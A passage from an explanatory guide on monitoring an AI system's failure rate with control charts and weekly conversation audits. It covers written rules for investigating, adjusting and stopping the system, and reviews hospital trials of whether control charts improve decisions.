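Reversals take longer than a side-by-side test because each week's audit covers only one version. If the new setting cuts the failure rate from 4% to 2%, the team needs about five weeks of 500-conversation audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a cut from 2% to 1.5% would take about ten months, which is probably not worth the trouble. The method also fails if one week's setting affects the next week's results, for instance if users who met a strict filter stop asking certain questions. A team should not reverse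 a fix for a serious danger just to measure the fix's effect.

### Writing the rules down

A chart shows when to investigate, but someone still has to decide who may change the system and by how much. The audit team could agree on rules like these:

1. A count of 20, or a CUSUM total above 11, starts an investigation within a day. The team audits another 500 conversations from the same week and checks for new releases, changes in traffic and changes to the judge.
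2. If the team finds a cause, it removes the cause. If the failure rate stays high and nobody can find one, the person responsible for the metric may adjust the filter, but by no more than a third of the excess.
3. After an adjustment, the setting stays put for at least four audits. The average of four readings has half the noise of one.
4. Each entry in the change log records the reading that prompted the change and the reading the team would have expected next without it.
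5. Every temporary restriction has an end date, and keeping it beyond that date requires fresh evidence.
6. Anyone on call may stop the system or roll back the latest release if there is a credible report of severe harm, or if something the team relied on for safety has failed. Restarting requires a second person's approval.

The limit of a third keeps the gain low, so needless corrections do little harm. The other figures are judgement calls, and a team whose system drifts quickly should shorten the four-audit wait.

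The last rule overrides the chart because a weekly count can't show every danger. For example, an answer that leads to a death adds only one failure to the total. When the possible harm is that severe, even a small chance of a real fault can justify stopping the system. Stopping should require less authority than restarting, since a needless stop usually interrupts service for a few hours.

According to the 2022 review by Feng and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration had proposed a similar arrangement, in which manufacturers would submit an "algorithm change protocol" setting out in advance how they would produce and test any modification. In medicine, following a simple dosing rule was associated with better control of warfarin, which gives some support to written limits on adjustment. No trial seems to have tested a protocol like the one above on people who run AI systems.

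### Whether control charts improve decisions

Most evidence on control charts in practice comes from hospitals. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) observed that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) usually interpreted variation using fixed standards, league tables and hypothesis tests. A league table always ranks some hospital last, even when all the hospitals are equally good.

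In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) randomly gave 221 Swedish health-care decision-makers either league tables or funnel plots of cancer care, and asked what they would do about each hospital. A funnel plot is a control chart for comparing hospitals, with wider limits for hospitals with fewer patients. Participants suggested action in 44% of cases with league tables and 21% with funnel plots. Funnel plots reduced unnecessary action and led to more appropriate decisions on average, but they also made people more likely to do nothing when action was needed. These were survey answers with no real consequences, so actual decisions might differ.

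Getting organisations to use control charts is a separate problem. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of the papers that 30 English hospitals prepared for their boards. Only 12% of the charts on quality and safety were control charts, and 14 of the hospitals used none. The NHS responded with a training programme called Making Data Count. In a non-randomised study, Kudrna and her co-authors found that hospitals that took the training early went on to use control charts nine times as much as similar hospitals that had not.

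A randomised trial did not confirm this. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, assigned 16 hospitals to immediate or later training, and 15 took part. The share of control charts in board papers rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in those still waiting. After adjustment, the difference was 9 points in favour of training, with a margin of error from 34 points against it to 52 points in favour. The researchers think the method was already spreading through the NHS, which had put the training materials online and promoted them at national events. If they had followed only the trained hospitals, the course would have appeared to cause the whole 30-point rise.

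All 33 trainees who gave feedback expected the training to improve their hospital's performance. The trial did not measure whether performance improved or whether boards made better decisions. Analysts could add notes to explain their charts, but of the 131 notes in the board papers, only about a quarter suggested a reason for the variation, and about a quarter suggested a remedy.

Three larger trials did measure what happened to patients. *Results of a multicentre randomised controlled trial of statistical process control charts* (Curran, Harper and colleagues, 2008) reports on infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, on 75 wards in 24 British hospitals. Rates fell by 32.3% on wards that received monthly control charts, by 19.6% on wards that received charts plus tools for diagnosing problems, and by 23.1% on comparison wards, which received neither. The differences between the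 groups were not statistically significant. Because rates also fell on the comparison wards, the trial does not show that control charts reduced infections, although Schmidtke and colleagues cite it as showing that they did. One sign of a benefit was that, after the trial began, the two groups with charts averaged 0.28 episodes outside the control limits, compared with 0.60 for the comparison wards.

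The staged trial in American hospitals had a clearer null result. Baker and his co-authors added weekly control charts to the usual monitoring of infections after surgery. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, against 24 from the usual monitoring, and uncovered many more infections where staff had departed from good practice in several ways. Yet infections followed 0.87% of operations with the charts and 0.79% without them. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 6% reduction to a 30% increase.

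The French trial is the strongest evidence for control charts. Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned 40 surgical departments to quarterly control charts or usual care, and analysed about 155,000 patients treated before and after the charts began. In departments with charts, the risk of death, intensive care, reoperation or a severe complication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the change in the other departments (margin of error 0.4 to 1.4). This means one patient avoided these outcomes for every 114 operations. Deaths and intensive care stays fell significantly, but severe complications alone did not.

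Besides the chart, each department had a surgeon and a colleague whom the researchers had trained to lead review meetings, log changes in care and draw up an improvement plan. On average, departments held seven meetings and recorded 20 changes over two years. Those that followed the programme closely improved more, but they may have been better organised to begin with. The trial therefore supports the programme as a whole, but cannot show how much of the benefit came from the control limits and how much from surgeons regularly discussing their results. A trial could separate the two effects by giving half of the departments the same meetings but graphs without control limits. A company with many product teams could run a similar trial on its own AI dashboards.
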